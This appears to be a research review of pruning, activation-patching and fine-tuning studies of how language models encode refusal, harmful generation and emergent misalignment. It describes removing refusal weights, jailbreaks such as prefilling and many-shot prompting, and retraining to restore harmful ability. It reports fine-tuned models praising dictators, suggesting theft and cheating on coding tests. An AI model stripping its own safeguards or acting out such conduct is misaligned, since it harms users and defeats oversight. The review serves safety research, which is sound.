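Weights A and B have the most negative harm scores, but B also has the highest benign score. If the researcher selects two weights for harm and protects the one with the highest benign score, they remove only A, and the loss on harmful replies rises by about 0.20. Ranking harm scores by absolute value would have put C first, even though removing C would lower that loss by about 0.30 and make the model more harmful.

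*Imprint Reader* (2026) also used signed scores, and both raised and lowered refusal by pruning Qwen3 14B. The refusal rate was 57.9% before pruning, 64.1% after pruning to maintain safety, and 55.4% after pruning to relax refusals.

The subtraction leaves in place any weights that benign tasks also need, so the method may miss part of what harmful generation depends on. For example, if writing malware depends partly on the weights for ordinary programming, those weights stay in the model.

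### Effects on harmful output and general ability

Orgad and colleagues computed the harm scores from 412 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection, paired with replies from a jailbroken version of the same model. They pruned roughly 0.0005% of the parameters, which would be about 40,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model. Pruning the same number of random weights of the same size had essentially no effect.

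A pruned model might give fewer harmful replies simply because it refuses more. To rule this out, the researchers also pruned a different set of weights to remove refusal and prefilled the first few words of each reply. A classifier then scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how willing and specific it was. On 100 further AdvBench requests, the best settings reduced harmfulness by 97% in Llama and Qwen 14B and by 92% in Qwen 32B, while accuracy on trivia questions from TriviaQA fell by at most 0.10.

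Those are the requests the researchers used to choose their settings. On HEx-PHI, a separate collection, the same attack scored 0.67 on the original Llama and 0.35 on the pruned one. It scored 0.13 and 0.46 on the pruned Qwen models. Pruning therefore removed much of the ability to write harmful content, but considerably less than one would infer from the first figures.

Pruning also had uneven effects on other jailbreaks. It cut harmfulness by over 99% when the attack combined translated requests with a role-playing instruction. But when the prompt contained 256 examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, Llama's harmfulness score fell only from 0.425 to 0.239, and with 16 examples it didn't fall.

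The pruned models often produced gibberish in place of harmful content. Qwen 14B, for example, answered a request about poisoning someone's food by repeating a single letter. Pruning lowered the coherence score of its replies to harmful requests from 0.96 to 0.75 but hardly changed its coherence on trivia questions. Some of the drop in harmfulness is therefore a loss of fluency on these subjects.

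General ability fell slightly, with average accuracy on a group of language benchmarks dropping from 0.63 to 0.58 in Llama and from 0.66 to 0.62 in Qwen 14B. Pruning the next-ranked weights instead of the top-ranked ones reduced harmfulness less and damaged Llama's general abilities more, particularly instruction following.

The largest side effect was on harmless questions about money. Llama refused 2.3% of ordinary requests for financial advice before pruning and 70.1% afterwards. The Qwen models nearly always answered, but after pruning Qwen 14B began with an apology in 73.0% of cases and Qwen 32B in 45.9%. Models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading, so the pruned weights may be involved in the whole topic, not only its harmful part.

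As a control, Orgad and colleagues used the same method to remove factual knowledge, and harmful generation declined roughly in proportion. They take this as evidence that harmful generation is unusually separable. But the comparison is uneven because useful answers to harmful requests depend on factual knowledge, while answering trivia questions doesn't depend on the ability to generate harmful content.

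### Transfer between kinds of harm

Different kinds of harmful content seem to depend on some of the same weights. Orgad and colleagues scored weights on one category of harm, pruned the model using those scores, and tested it on other categories. When scoring, they excluded requests that also belonged to the category being tested. For example, they left a request for malware that steals personal data out of the malware set when testing on privacy violations. Pruning for any one category substantially reduced harmful output in all the others. The sets of weights for different harms also overlapped more with each other than with the weights for trivia questions.

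This is good evidence that the categories share weights, but the shared weights might not encode a concept of harm. All the replies came from jailbroken chat models complying with requests they would normally refuse, so the shared weights could support compliance with forbidden requests in general. The spillover onto financial advice also fits this reading.

The result is also consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that the harmfulness direction varies between categories, because a model could detect different harms separately but generate text about them with the same weights.

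### Producing, refusing and recognizing harm

Orgad and colleagues next measured whether pruned models could still refuse harmful requests, classify requests as harmful or harmless, and explain why. To target refusal, they also removed the weights with the most positive harm scores, such as C in the example.

| Measure | Llama: original | Generation pruned | Refusal pruned | Qwen 14B: original | Generation pruned | Refusal pruned |
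|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of replies (0–1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Harmful requests refused | 85% | 99% | 6% | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 90% | 63% |
| Harmless requests called harmless | 98% | 68% | 61% | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| Quality of explanations (1–5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

Apart from the refusal rates, the figures for the original and generation-pruned models come from prefilled replies, while those for the refusal-pruned models do not.

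The researchers call the first two rows a double dissociation, since pruning the generation weights doesn't impair refusal and pruning the refusal weights doesn't impair generation. But these rows alone are also compatible with a single tendency to comply, which would raise one measure as it lowered the other. The separation between the two sets of weights is also uninformative, because they come from opposite ends of the same ranking.

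Removing the generation weights and refusal together better tests whether those weights affect only the willingness to comply. If they do, harmful content should return once refusal is gone and the reply has already begun. Instead, the models produced much less harmful content without explicitly refusing, so they had lost something besides willingness.

Refusal also seems to be concentrated in fewer layers than harmful generation. Pruning the refusal weights in five to seven consecutive layers worked about as well as pruning them throughout the model. These were layers 11 to 15 of 32 in Llama, 24 to 29 of 48 in Qwen 14B, and 40 to 46 of 64 in Qwen 32B. No such short range worked for harmful generation, which required pruning half the layers in Llama. In the Qwen models, even the best half fell well short of the full effect. However, the refusal test used Wei and colleagues' refusal weights,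 which are about 2,600 times as numerous as the signed method's, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

Orgad and colleagues describe recognition of harm as largely intact after harmful generation is pruned. That is roughly true for harmful requests, but the pruned Llama classified 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%. The ability that survived was also seldom visible in normal use, when the response was not prefilled. Without prefilling, the pruned Qwen 14B refused 91% of prompts asking whether a request was harmful and 99% of those asking it to explain the harm.

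Pruning refusal did more damage to recognition. Llama more often labeled harmless requests as harmful, and Qwen missed more harmful requests. After the larger pruning with Wei and colleagues' method, Qwen explained that a request about pirating software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" is ambiguous. So refusal and recognition are not fully separate, at least when researchers remove refusal.

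The researchers could prune harm detection selectively only in Qwen. In Llama, removing it also ruined the model's general abilities. After pruning, Qwen answered "no" whenever asked if a request was harmful, yet it still refused 81% of harmful requests. Its explanations still scored 4.5 out of 5, so the pruning may have affected only how it answered a yes-or-no question. The result therefore doesn't establish that a model can refuse harmful requests without recognizing them.

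*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports a similar split with another pruning method. After pruning, the models assigned higher probability to refusal phrases and lower probability to the openings of unsafe replies, but predicted the text of unsafe prompts about as well as before. The paper infers that understanding is preserved, although predicting the words of a request is a much weaker test of understanding than judging whether the request is harmful.

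### Separability during training

OLMo 3 7B is useful for studying where this structure comes from, because its developers published checkpoints from each stage of training. Three stages of pretraining come first. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on example replies, direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to prefer better replies to worse ones, and reinforcement learning (RL) follows. The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness that Orgad and colleagues achieved while losing at most 0.10 in trivia accuracy:

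| Stage | Prefilling | Refusal removed, then prefilling |
|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 47.1% | not tested |
| Midtraining | 54.7% | not tested |
| Long-context training | 77.6% | not tested |
| SFT | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| DPO | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| RL | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After SFT, pruning seems to work mostly by making the model refuse more, since the benefit shrinks when refusal is removed. After DPO, pruning removes harmful content even without refusal. A 0.10 drop in accuracy is a lot to allow for a model that starts at about 0.44, but the jump from SFT to DPO remains when the allowed drop is 0.05, with reductions of 38.5% after SFT and 83.1% after DPO.

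Orgad and colleagues conclude that safety training concentrates harmful generation in a compact set of weights. Their result for Mistral 7B Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, supports this conclusion. With refusal removed, pruning reduced the model's harmfulness by only 39.7%.

They also state that safety-trained models are more separable than their pretrained versions in every family, but their figures for Qwen don't support this. With prefilling alone, the reduction was 97.2% in the pretrained Qwen 14B and 96.3% in the chat version, and the 32B models showed the same pattern. The researchers point out that the pretrained Qwen models already refuse some requests, so their pretraining data probably included examples of refusal. That would reconcile the Qwen results with the hypothesis, but nobody outside the company can easily check it.

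The OLMo results don't isolate the effect of DPO, because DPO came after SFT and used different data. The cause could be the preference training, the additional safety examples or simply more training. The researchers acknowledge this and say a controlled training experiment would be needed. Model size also matters. In Qwen2.5, harmful generation was inseparable at 1.5B, separable with a significant trade-off at 7B, and most separable at 14B and 32B.

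### Pruning and emergent misalignment

Shared weights could explain emergent misalignment. If fine-tuning on bad medical advice strengthens weights that also contribute to other kinds of bad behaviour, the model should behave worse in other areas too. Removing those weights before fine-tuning should then confine the bad behaviour to medical advice.

Orgad and colleagues tested this with three datasets, one each of bad medical advice, dangerous advice about extreme sports and risky financial advice. They used 1,000 examples from a dataset to choose the weights to prune, then fine-tuned the pruned model on another 5,000. GPT-4o judged the model's answers to eight open-ended questions. An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent and outside the subject of the fine-tuning data.

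Pruning substantially reduced emergent misalignment when the weights to remove were chosen with the same dataset later used for fine-tuning. For example, when a user said she was fed up with her husband, Qwen 14B fine-tuned on bad medical advice proposed stealing from him, while a copy pruned before the same fine-tuning suggested couples therapy. Removing weights chosen with a different dataset was about as effective in most but not all combinations, so the three kinds of advice share some, though not necessarily all, of what drives the effect.

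The pruned models still learned the narrow behaviour. After fine-tuning, they gave bad medical advice about as readily as unpruned models did, even in reply to the prompts used for pruning, so pruning had not simply stopped them learning from the data. Pruning did sometimes have side effects. For example, Qwen 14B's coding performance dropped significantly after pruning for extreme sports.

Removing the weights for answering harmful requests reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less than removing the weights selected using the bad advice. Helping with a harmful request and volunteering harmful advice therefore seem to depend on largely different weights, which counts against a single mechanism for all harm. Each behavior's weights are shared across its subjects, which is compatible with the activation studies that link emergent misalignment to persona features.

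### A causal mediation study

In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) propose that in small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models, early layers determine whether a prompt is harmful, MLP blocks in late layers produce the response along with a signal about its harmfulness, and a few neurons in the final layer act as a gate.

They used activation patching on pairs of similar prompts, such as requests for a tutorial on making a bomb and on making a book. For each part $M$ of the model, they copied in activations from the harmless prompt and measured the indirect effect on the next-token probabilities:

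$$\mathrm{IE}(M) = \lVert P_{\text{harmful}} - P_{\text{harmless}} \rVert - \lVert P^{*}_{\text{harmful}}(M) - P_{\text{harmless}} \rVert$$

$P^{*}$ is the distribution after copying, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences over all tokens. If copying reduces the distance from 1.2 to 0.9, the effect is 0.3. Effects were close to zero in the middle layers and positive in late layers, mainly in MLP blocks, except in the final layer, where they were negative. They were also negative in the first layer's attention block.

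These measurements only weakly support the proposed arrangement. The prompts differ in topic as well as harm, so a positive effect may only mean that late layers encode the difference in topic, such as bombs versus books. A negative effect in the first attention block might reflect early processing of harm, but it could also occur because mismatched activations disrupt the computation.

The negative effect in the final layer is puzzling because copying all the activations that leave this layer should reproduce the harmless output exactly, giving the largest possible positive effect. Either the copying replaced something else, or the tokens in the two prompts didn't line up.

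The evidence for a gate comes largely from the bomb and book prompts. Copying activations in layer 22 of Qwen2.5 7B changed the most likely next token from "calor" to "shelter", which Ganguli and Moraffah interpret as a safeguard failing. Neither word looks like the start of a refusal or of instructions. Small blocks of neurons had no significant effect individually. They infer from this that a sparse set is responsible, but a function spread over many neurons would give the same result. A defence that steered three late layers improved the model's performance by only about 4%.

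In their search, Orgad and colleagues also found that pruning a few layers in the middle or upper-middle of the network was enough to remove refusal. The models differ, but this result makes it less likely that the refusal gate is in the final layer.

### Necessity and recovery

Pruning shows that a model needs certain weights for a behaviour, but not that those weights are enough to produce it. Harmful generation also depends on grammar, facts and reasoning, and the method is designed to spare the weights most important for these. The pruned set is not unique, since pruning the next-ranked weights also reduced harmfulness. The scores used to rank the weights estimate the effect of removing one weight at a time, so they can miss weights that substitute for one another.

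Further training can also change which parameters a model depends on. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes a method that gradually prunes a model's most important safety neurons during fine-tuning. The resulting model has more robust safety behaviour, and pruning random neurons doesn't bring the same benefit. This suggests that other parts of a network can take over the role of neurons removed during training.

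Fine-tuning on only 30 harmful examples restored some of the pruned models' ability to generate harmful content. The automatic classifier gave some of these replies nearly the same scores as replies from unpruned models, but many only imitated the format of a harmful answer. Another model rated how useful the replies would be to a malicious user. After the same fine-tuning, unpruned models had a median rating of 9 out of 10, and the pruned models' ratings were lower. Pruning had evidently left much of the underlying knowledge in place, and a little training made some of it usable again.

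## Fine-tuning studies of emergent misalignment and a common persona structure

Emergent misalignment is the strongest evidence so far that safety dispositions share structure. Researchers only supply bad examples on one subject, and ordinary training on them changes how the model treats harm, truth and power on many others. Steering and pruning studies are weaker evidence because the researcher picks the direction or the weights, and that choice can create the effect.

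### The original finding and its control

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the security flaws. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators, recommended crimes or argued for enslaving humans when asked questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, but only 6% on 48 that they had registered in advance.

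The broad misalignment largely disappeared when the user asked for the same code for a security course. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that secure code didn't cause it either. General damage from fine-tuning can't easily explain this, because the two insecure datasets contain nearly the same text. They differ in what the answers imply about the assistant, which is probably malicious if it slips vulnerabilities into a user's code but not if it supplies them to a teacher.

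Emergent misalignment suggests that the model represents the author's character and uses that representation on every subject. Training on insecure code would then shift the representation and change the model's answers everywhere. Alternatively, the weight changes that help the model produce insecure code might also affect other behaviours, with no representation of character connecting them.

### A misalignment direction shared between fine-tunes

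Soligo and colleagues (2025) found a direction that seemed to control misalignment in general. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), they computed the difference in means between a misaligned model's misaligned and aligned answers. Adding the direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and ablating it from many other misaligned models made them more aligned. Directions from models trained on different datasets had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026).

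The ablation result is better evidence of shared structure than the cosine similarities, because a direction found in one model changed the behaviour of models fine-tuned on different data. However, Soligo and colleagues also found directions for specific kinds of misalignment, so the general direction wasn't the only relevant one. The general direction also came from a model that was already misaligned, so it can't show whether the structure existed before fine-tuning.

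### OpenAI's persona features

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI showed that training data other than insecure code can also cause emergent misalignment. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these subjects made it broadly misaligned, as measured on 44 test prompts, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. For example, when a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

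Emergent misalignment was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests as in one that had, so it can't simply be the loss of refusal training.

To find what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from GPT-4o's pretraining text. They measured each feature's average activity on the test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity rose most. They then steered the model with each one, choosing the strength so that at most 10% of replies were incoherent. Adding any one of the ten features that stood out made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

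The most powerful of the ten responds mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text and, in chat data, to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona. Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona feature. The increase in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the subjects they tested.

One proposed explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, some of them malicious. When the model is fine-tuned on bad car advice, strengthening a malicious character makes that advice more probable, which reduces the training error, but it also makes the character's other habits more probable.

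The ten features have related but distinct directions, so they don't represent a single villainous persona. Most of them concern sarcasm, satire or fiction. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal actions without making it less accurate, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire produced factual errors. Harmfulness and truthfulness can therefore change independently even within emergent misalignment. Each training set produced its own mixture of misbehaviour, and none of these mixtures matched the effect of a single feature.

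Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on examples of cheating on coding tests. The resulting model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but it more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have. Steering the original model with a separate deception feature increased this behaviour, but steering it with the toxic persona feature did not.

OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features whose activity had fallen most. The one with the largest fall is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, and incoherence stayed below 1%. Suppressing it made replies whimsical and abstract, much like those of the characters far from the assistant on the Assistant Axis. But many of the features that best restored good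 behaviour caused only limited misalignment when suppressed in the original model. Weakening the assistant character therefore doesn't seem to be enough to cause misalignment unless something else takes its place.

### Replication in open-weight models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and compared it with a copy trained on good advice about the same subject, to cancel out changes due to the subject. On Betley and colleagues' eight questions, the models trained on bad advice had misalignment rates of 17% to 35%.

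Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation became more active in all four models, while those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active. About 20% of the features that the researchers picked by hand as plausible causes induced misalignment when used for steering. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, produced a misalignment rate of 62%, well above the rate from fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features with similar shifts in activation almost never induced misalignment.

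These results support the idea of persona features but weaken the case for a single persona. The three strongest features in Gemma 2 9B produced quite different replies to the same prompt: dreams of being worshipped, strict rules about the morality of men and women, and calls for mass mobilization. The features that best induced misalignment also weren't reliably the best at removing it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the strongest inducing feature failed to realign the models across all three subjects. A feature can therefore be capable of causing misalignment without being the one through which fine-tuning caused it.

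### Extracting a persona subspace before fine-tuning

Nadaf looked for the structure in Qwen2.5 14B Instruct before any harmful training. The model answered 12 questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) under a neutral system prompt. It then read each answer twice, once with a system prompt that described the writer as dangerously reckless and once with one that described the writer as carefully cautious. Since the answer was identical both times, the difference in activations over its tokens could only come from the system prompt.

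For each domain, Nadaf collected these differences across 24 layers and kept the four perpendicular directions that captured most of them. The result is a four-dimensional subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional activations. To compare two domains $i$ and $j$, let the columns of $U_i$ and $U_j$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span their subspaces. The overlap is

$$\Omega_{ij} = \frac{1}{4}\,\lVert U_i^\top U_j \rVert_F^2$$

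which adds up the squared dot products between the two sets of vectors and divides by four. It is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. With one direction per domain and no division, it would be the squared cosine similarity.

The average overlap between domains was 0.513, which is 657 times the overlap expected between two random subspaces ($4/5120$, or about 0.0008). Code overlapped with the other domains about as much as they did with each other, which matters because the original finding involved code.

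The comparison with chance is less impressive than it sounds, because Nadaf also found high overlap for two other contrasts using the same method. Subspaces for writing style, such as formal against casual, had an overlap of 0.801 between domains. Subspaces for topic had an overlap of 0.455, about 580 times chance. Almost any contrast in the system prompt apparently produces similar subspaces in different domains, partly because the prompts are worded similarly.

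Nadaf therefore tested whether the persona subspace merely captures style. He combined the four domains into a shared eight-dimensional subspace for each contrast. The persona and style subspaces overlapped by only 0.182, so about 82% of the persona subspace lay outside the style subspace. This is a reasonable answer to the objection, although reckless and cautious writers presumably do sound different, and the overlap is still far above chance.

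### Removing and adding the subspace

After ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice, 27.7% of the model's answers to a wide set of questions were misaligned. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the activations at layers 18, 24 and 30 throughout fine-tuning, the rate was 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size resulted in a rate of 27.5%.

He also added the subspace to the original model, which had never seen the bad advice. As he increased the strength, the misalignment rate rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4%, while at least 98% of the replies remained coherent. A random vector of the same length caused no misalignment.

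Each of these results has a problem that weakens the case that the subspace is both necessary and sufficient for emergent misalignment. The fine-tune that never became broadly misaligned also failed to learn the narrow behavior, as its score for giving bad advice in the trained domain fell from 0.902 to 0.000. A model that hasn't learned to give bad medical advice, for example, can't generalize that behavior to other subjects.

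Both scores depend on the same judge's alignment ratings, so they aren't independent, and anything that raised alignment everywhere would lower both. Nadaf acknowledges that he may have removed the ability to represent a bad character at all. Orgad and colleagues' pruning experiments are less ambiguous, because their models still learned the narrow behaviour while broad misalignment fell.

The random control is also weak, because a random subspace contains very little of the variation in a model's activations and removing it hardly changes anything. Nadaf didn't run a fairer control, which would have removed a subspace that the model used as much as the persona one. Because the persona subspace had an average cosine of 0.565 with the assistant direction, he checked whether the effect came from damage to the assistant character. Removing only the part perpendicular to that direction still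 gave 0.0%.

Adding the subspace can produce misalignment, which is unsurprising because the subspace was built from descriptions of a reckless and harmful writer. Steering with an "evil" persona vector has much the same effect. Neither result shows that fine-tuning produces misalignment in this way.

In the most informative test, Nadaf took a model that was already misaligned and removed the subspace only while the model generated its answers. This eliminated 36% of the misalignment (95% interval 17% to 52%), while removing a random subspace eliminated none. The fine-tuned model was therefore using the subspace, though perhaps for only about a third of its misaligned behaviour.

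Preventing the weights from changing along the subspace barely changed misalignment, which was 26.6% instead of 26.7%. Presumably the training changed other activations, which the model's existing layers converted into movement along the subspace. Protecting a direction from direct changes to the weights therefore may not protect the disposition it controls.

These results all come from one author's experiments on one 14-billion-parameter model, using one fine-tuning method. The model had been through assistant training, so the experiments can't show whether pretraining or assistant training created the subspace.

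### What the first training step forecasts

If the connection between bad code and general misalignment exists before fine-tuning, the very first update should already push the model towards misaligned answers. To measure this, Nadaf paired a misaligned answer $a^+$ with an aligned answer $a^-$ to each of a set of unrelated prompts $q$, and defined the margin

$$M = \log P(a^+ \mid q) - \log P(a^- \mid q)$$

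Let $L$ be the error on the fine-tuning data. The first step of the usual training algorithm moves every weight by the same amount, up or down, in the direction $u = -\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L)$. The forecast for a prompt is then

$$R = \nabla M \cdot u$$

In a model with two weights, suppose $\nabla L = (-0.2, 0.5)$ and $\nabla M = (3, 1)$. The first step is in the direction $u = (1, -1)$, so $R = 3 - 1 = 2$. A positive $R$ means the step makes the misaligned answer relatively more probable.

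Insecure code had a higher $R$ than the same code in an educational setting for 69% of 75 prompt groups. The difference was consistent but small, at about 7% of the push the two datasets shared. $R$ also correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the margin on each group moved, up to 375 steps later.

The forecast mostly identifies prompts on which any fine-tuning easily changes the margin, and it worked for the educational data too. After adjusting for scale, ordinary harmless chat pushed slightly more towards the misaligned answers than insecure code did. The calculation also doesn't involve the persona subspace, so it can't show that the first step acts through that subspace.

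The model's answers are a bigger difficulty. After fine-tuning on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of them were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after fine-tuning on educational code. Betley and colleagues found the reverse, so the control result that makes the persona explanation attractive did not reproduce in this model.

Nadaf also tested the idea that bad advice acts as evidence about an author. If it does, the same amount of bad data should cause more misalignment when it covers several subjects, because the advice is harder to explain as ignorance of a single subject. A mixture of four domains produced 26.9% misaligned answers, compared with an average of 15.4% for single domains, but the difference wasn't statistically reliable. The mixture had a larger effect than the combined single-domain models when measured only by the probability of misaligned answers, but the effect was smaller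 on the full margin, which also counts the aligned answers. The evidence for an author representation is therefore weaker here than the evidence that the domains share something.

### Where the common direction fails

Li and colleagues challenge the common direction on the ground that the evidence for it came from similar datasets. Bad medical, financial and sports advice all consist of a user asking for a recommendation and an assistant giving a harmful one. They extracted misalignment directions from models trained on more varied data, including odd aesthetic preferences and versions of the advice rewritten as code:

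| Model | Training sets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

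The similarity holds among datasets written as advice or chat, but mostly disappears between these and code. Format explains some of this difference, because rewriting the medical advice as code with the same content lowered the cosine similarity to 0.46. Changing a dataset from advice to another format also made it cause less misalignment.

The ablation test is stronger evidence than the low cosine, which could just mean that the direction from a code model includes features of code. Olmo fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

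Ablating the insecure-code direction could increase misalignment in the medical model if that model's activations normally lie on the aligned side of the direction, because ablation would then remove a component that suppresses misalignment. But the comparison doesn't include ablating a random direction, so some of the increase may come from disturbing the model at that layer. The result does show that ablating a misalignment direction from one fine-tuned model can fail to reduce misalignment in another, or even increase it.

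Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation. They found that a fine-tuned model gave its most evil answers to prompts whose activations in the original model were close to those of the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between this distance and evilness averaged −0.73. They argue that if fine-tuning simply acted like an instruction to be evil, the model should be evil on all prompts. When they instead prompted four models to be evil, the average correlation was only −0.08.

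The correlations behind that average vary widely. With the evil prompt, the correlation was 0.69 in Gemma 3 27B but −0.66 in Olmo, almost the same as the −0.65 in Olmo after fine-tuning on insecure code. The persona explanation also allows a persona to be more active on some prompts than on others. Fine-tuning could strengthen a malicious persona mostly in contexts that resemble the training data, which would produce the pattern that Li and colleagues found. Their results rule out a complete switch to an evil persona, but not a partial switch that depends on context.

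### The effect of the training method

The effect of the same data can also depend on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources, learns a small addition to the weights and limits how complex the change can be. After training on insecure code, 3.4% of Qwen2.5 32B's answers were misaligned with LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. LoRA moved the activations towards a direction for a misaligned persona, while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away.

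Their explanation is that when training can make only simple changes to a model, strengthening an existing persona is an easy way to make insecure code more likely. When training can make more complex changes, it can change the model's coding behaviour directly. Training on bad medical advice caused broad misalignment even with full fine-tuning, perhaps because such advice is closer to the persona than insecure code is.

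Drake and Eberstadt also found evidence that the persona direction contributes to misalignment. Ablating it from a model trained on overtly harmful data lowered misalignment from 21% to 10%. But steering a model away from the direction during fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised misalignment from about 24% to 50%, which seems to contradict Nadaf's result.

The two interventions differ in whether training can compensate for them within the persona subspace. Suppose the bad examples require a persona strength of 1. If steering subtracts 1 during training, the weights have to supply 2, and the model is left with a strength of 2 once the steering stops. Removing the subspace entirely prevents this compensation, because whatever the weights supply along it becomes zero. Compensation would also explain why steering towards a bad trait during fine-tuning can prevent the model from acquiring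 it, as persona-vector studies report.

### Shared attention heads and shared function

Two fine-tunes might move activations in the same direction using different parts of the network. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) tested this on three LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5 3B, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice.

They first computed a misalignment direction for each fine-tuned model. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the layer 23 activations towards that direction. For each fine-tuned model, they kept the five heads with the largest effect out of the 368 before that layer. Three of the five were the same in all three fine-tuned models.

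This overlap is very unlikely to be a coincidence. All the selected heads lay in layers 17 to 22, which contain 96 heads. If the researchers had picked five of these at random for each model, the expected number of heads common to all three would be $96 \times (5/96)^3$, or about 0.01.

Recurring locations don't establish that the heads matter for behaviour, so Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each model's five heads with those from the original model during generation. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers:

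| Intervention | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 50.7 | 41.7 |
| Replace the five selected heads | 22.9 | 12.5 | 11.1 |
| Replace five random heads in the same layers | 33.5 | 55.3 | 42.6 |

The effect is large for financial and sports advice and more modest for medical advice. Coherence didn't fall in any of the models.

The same heads could still do different things in different fine-tunes. To test this, Haseeb and Tahir transplanted the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tune to another and measured the model's preference for a fixed misaligned answer over an aligned one. The financial model's preference was 0.013. It fell to −0.107 with head outputs from the original model, but only to −0.037 with those from the medical model. The medical model's outputs therefore recovered 0.070 of the lost 0.120, a little under 60%.

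Across the six possible transplants, average recovery ranged from 59% to 119%. The heads therefore seem largely interchangeable, at least in their effect on this preference. But the test used only nine pairs of answers, all written by the medical model, and recovery on individual pairs ranged from 2% to 273%. Haseeb and Tahir didn't test whether transplanted heads restore misalignment in text the model writes itself.

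These fine-tunes were also only partly independent. They started from the same model and used the same training recipe, and all three datasets belong to the advice group whose directions Li and colleagues found to be similar. The experiment supports a common mechanism within that group, but does not show whether a model trained on insecure code would use the same heads.

### The persona claim that survives

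Several features with different effects control misalignment in the same model, and a direction from one dataset can make a model trained on another dataset worse. This makes it hard to defend the strongest version of the claim, which is that every case of emergent misalignment activates one evil persona that a developer could find once and remove.

A more modest version of the idea of a common persona structure fits the evidence well. In this version, a model has several overlapping representations of character before harmful fine-tuning. Training on bad advice tends to strengthen some of these and weaken the assistant persona, which spreads the effect to other subjects. Which ones it strengthens, and how much, depends on the form of the data, the training method and the model. Nadaf finds that code shares a persona subspace with the other domains, while Li and colleagues find that insecure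 code produces its own direction. These findings are compatible because a model can contain a common structure that some kinds of training don't use.

On this account, a developer who accidentally trains a model on harmful medical advice should expect its financial advice to get worse too. The effects on refusal, honesty and sycophancy are much less certain. The usual test counts any sufficiently malicious answer as misaligned, so a high misalignment rate can come from one kind of misbehaviour or from many. Wang and colleagues measured the kinds separately and found that they didn't all rise together. The model that learned to cheat on coding tests became more deceptive but didn't score as misaligned at all.

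## Side effects of steering across many behaviours

Suppose a researcher steers a model towards flattery and it refuses less often. This result alone doesn't show that flattery and refusal are specifically related, because the same vector may have changed dozens of other behaviours just as much. To find out, researchers have to steer each behaviour separately and measure the effect on many others. The results form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

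Each entry is easier to interpret alongside the rest of the matrix. Large entries across a whole row mean that the vector affects nearly every behaviour measured, while large entries down a whole column mean that the behaviour changes under almost any steering. The matrix also includes effects in both directions, since steering behaviour A can affect B differently from how steering B affects A, even in sign. With thousands of entries, researchers can test whether cosine similarity predicts side effects in general.

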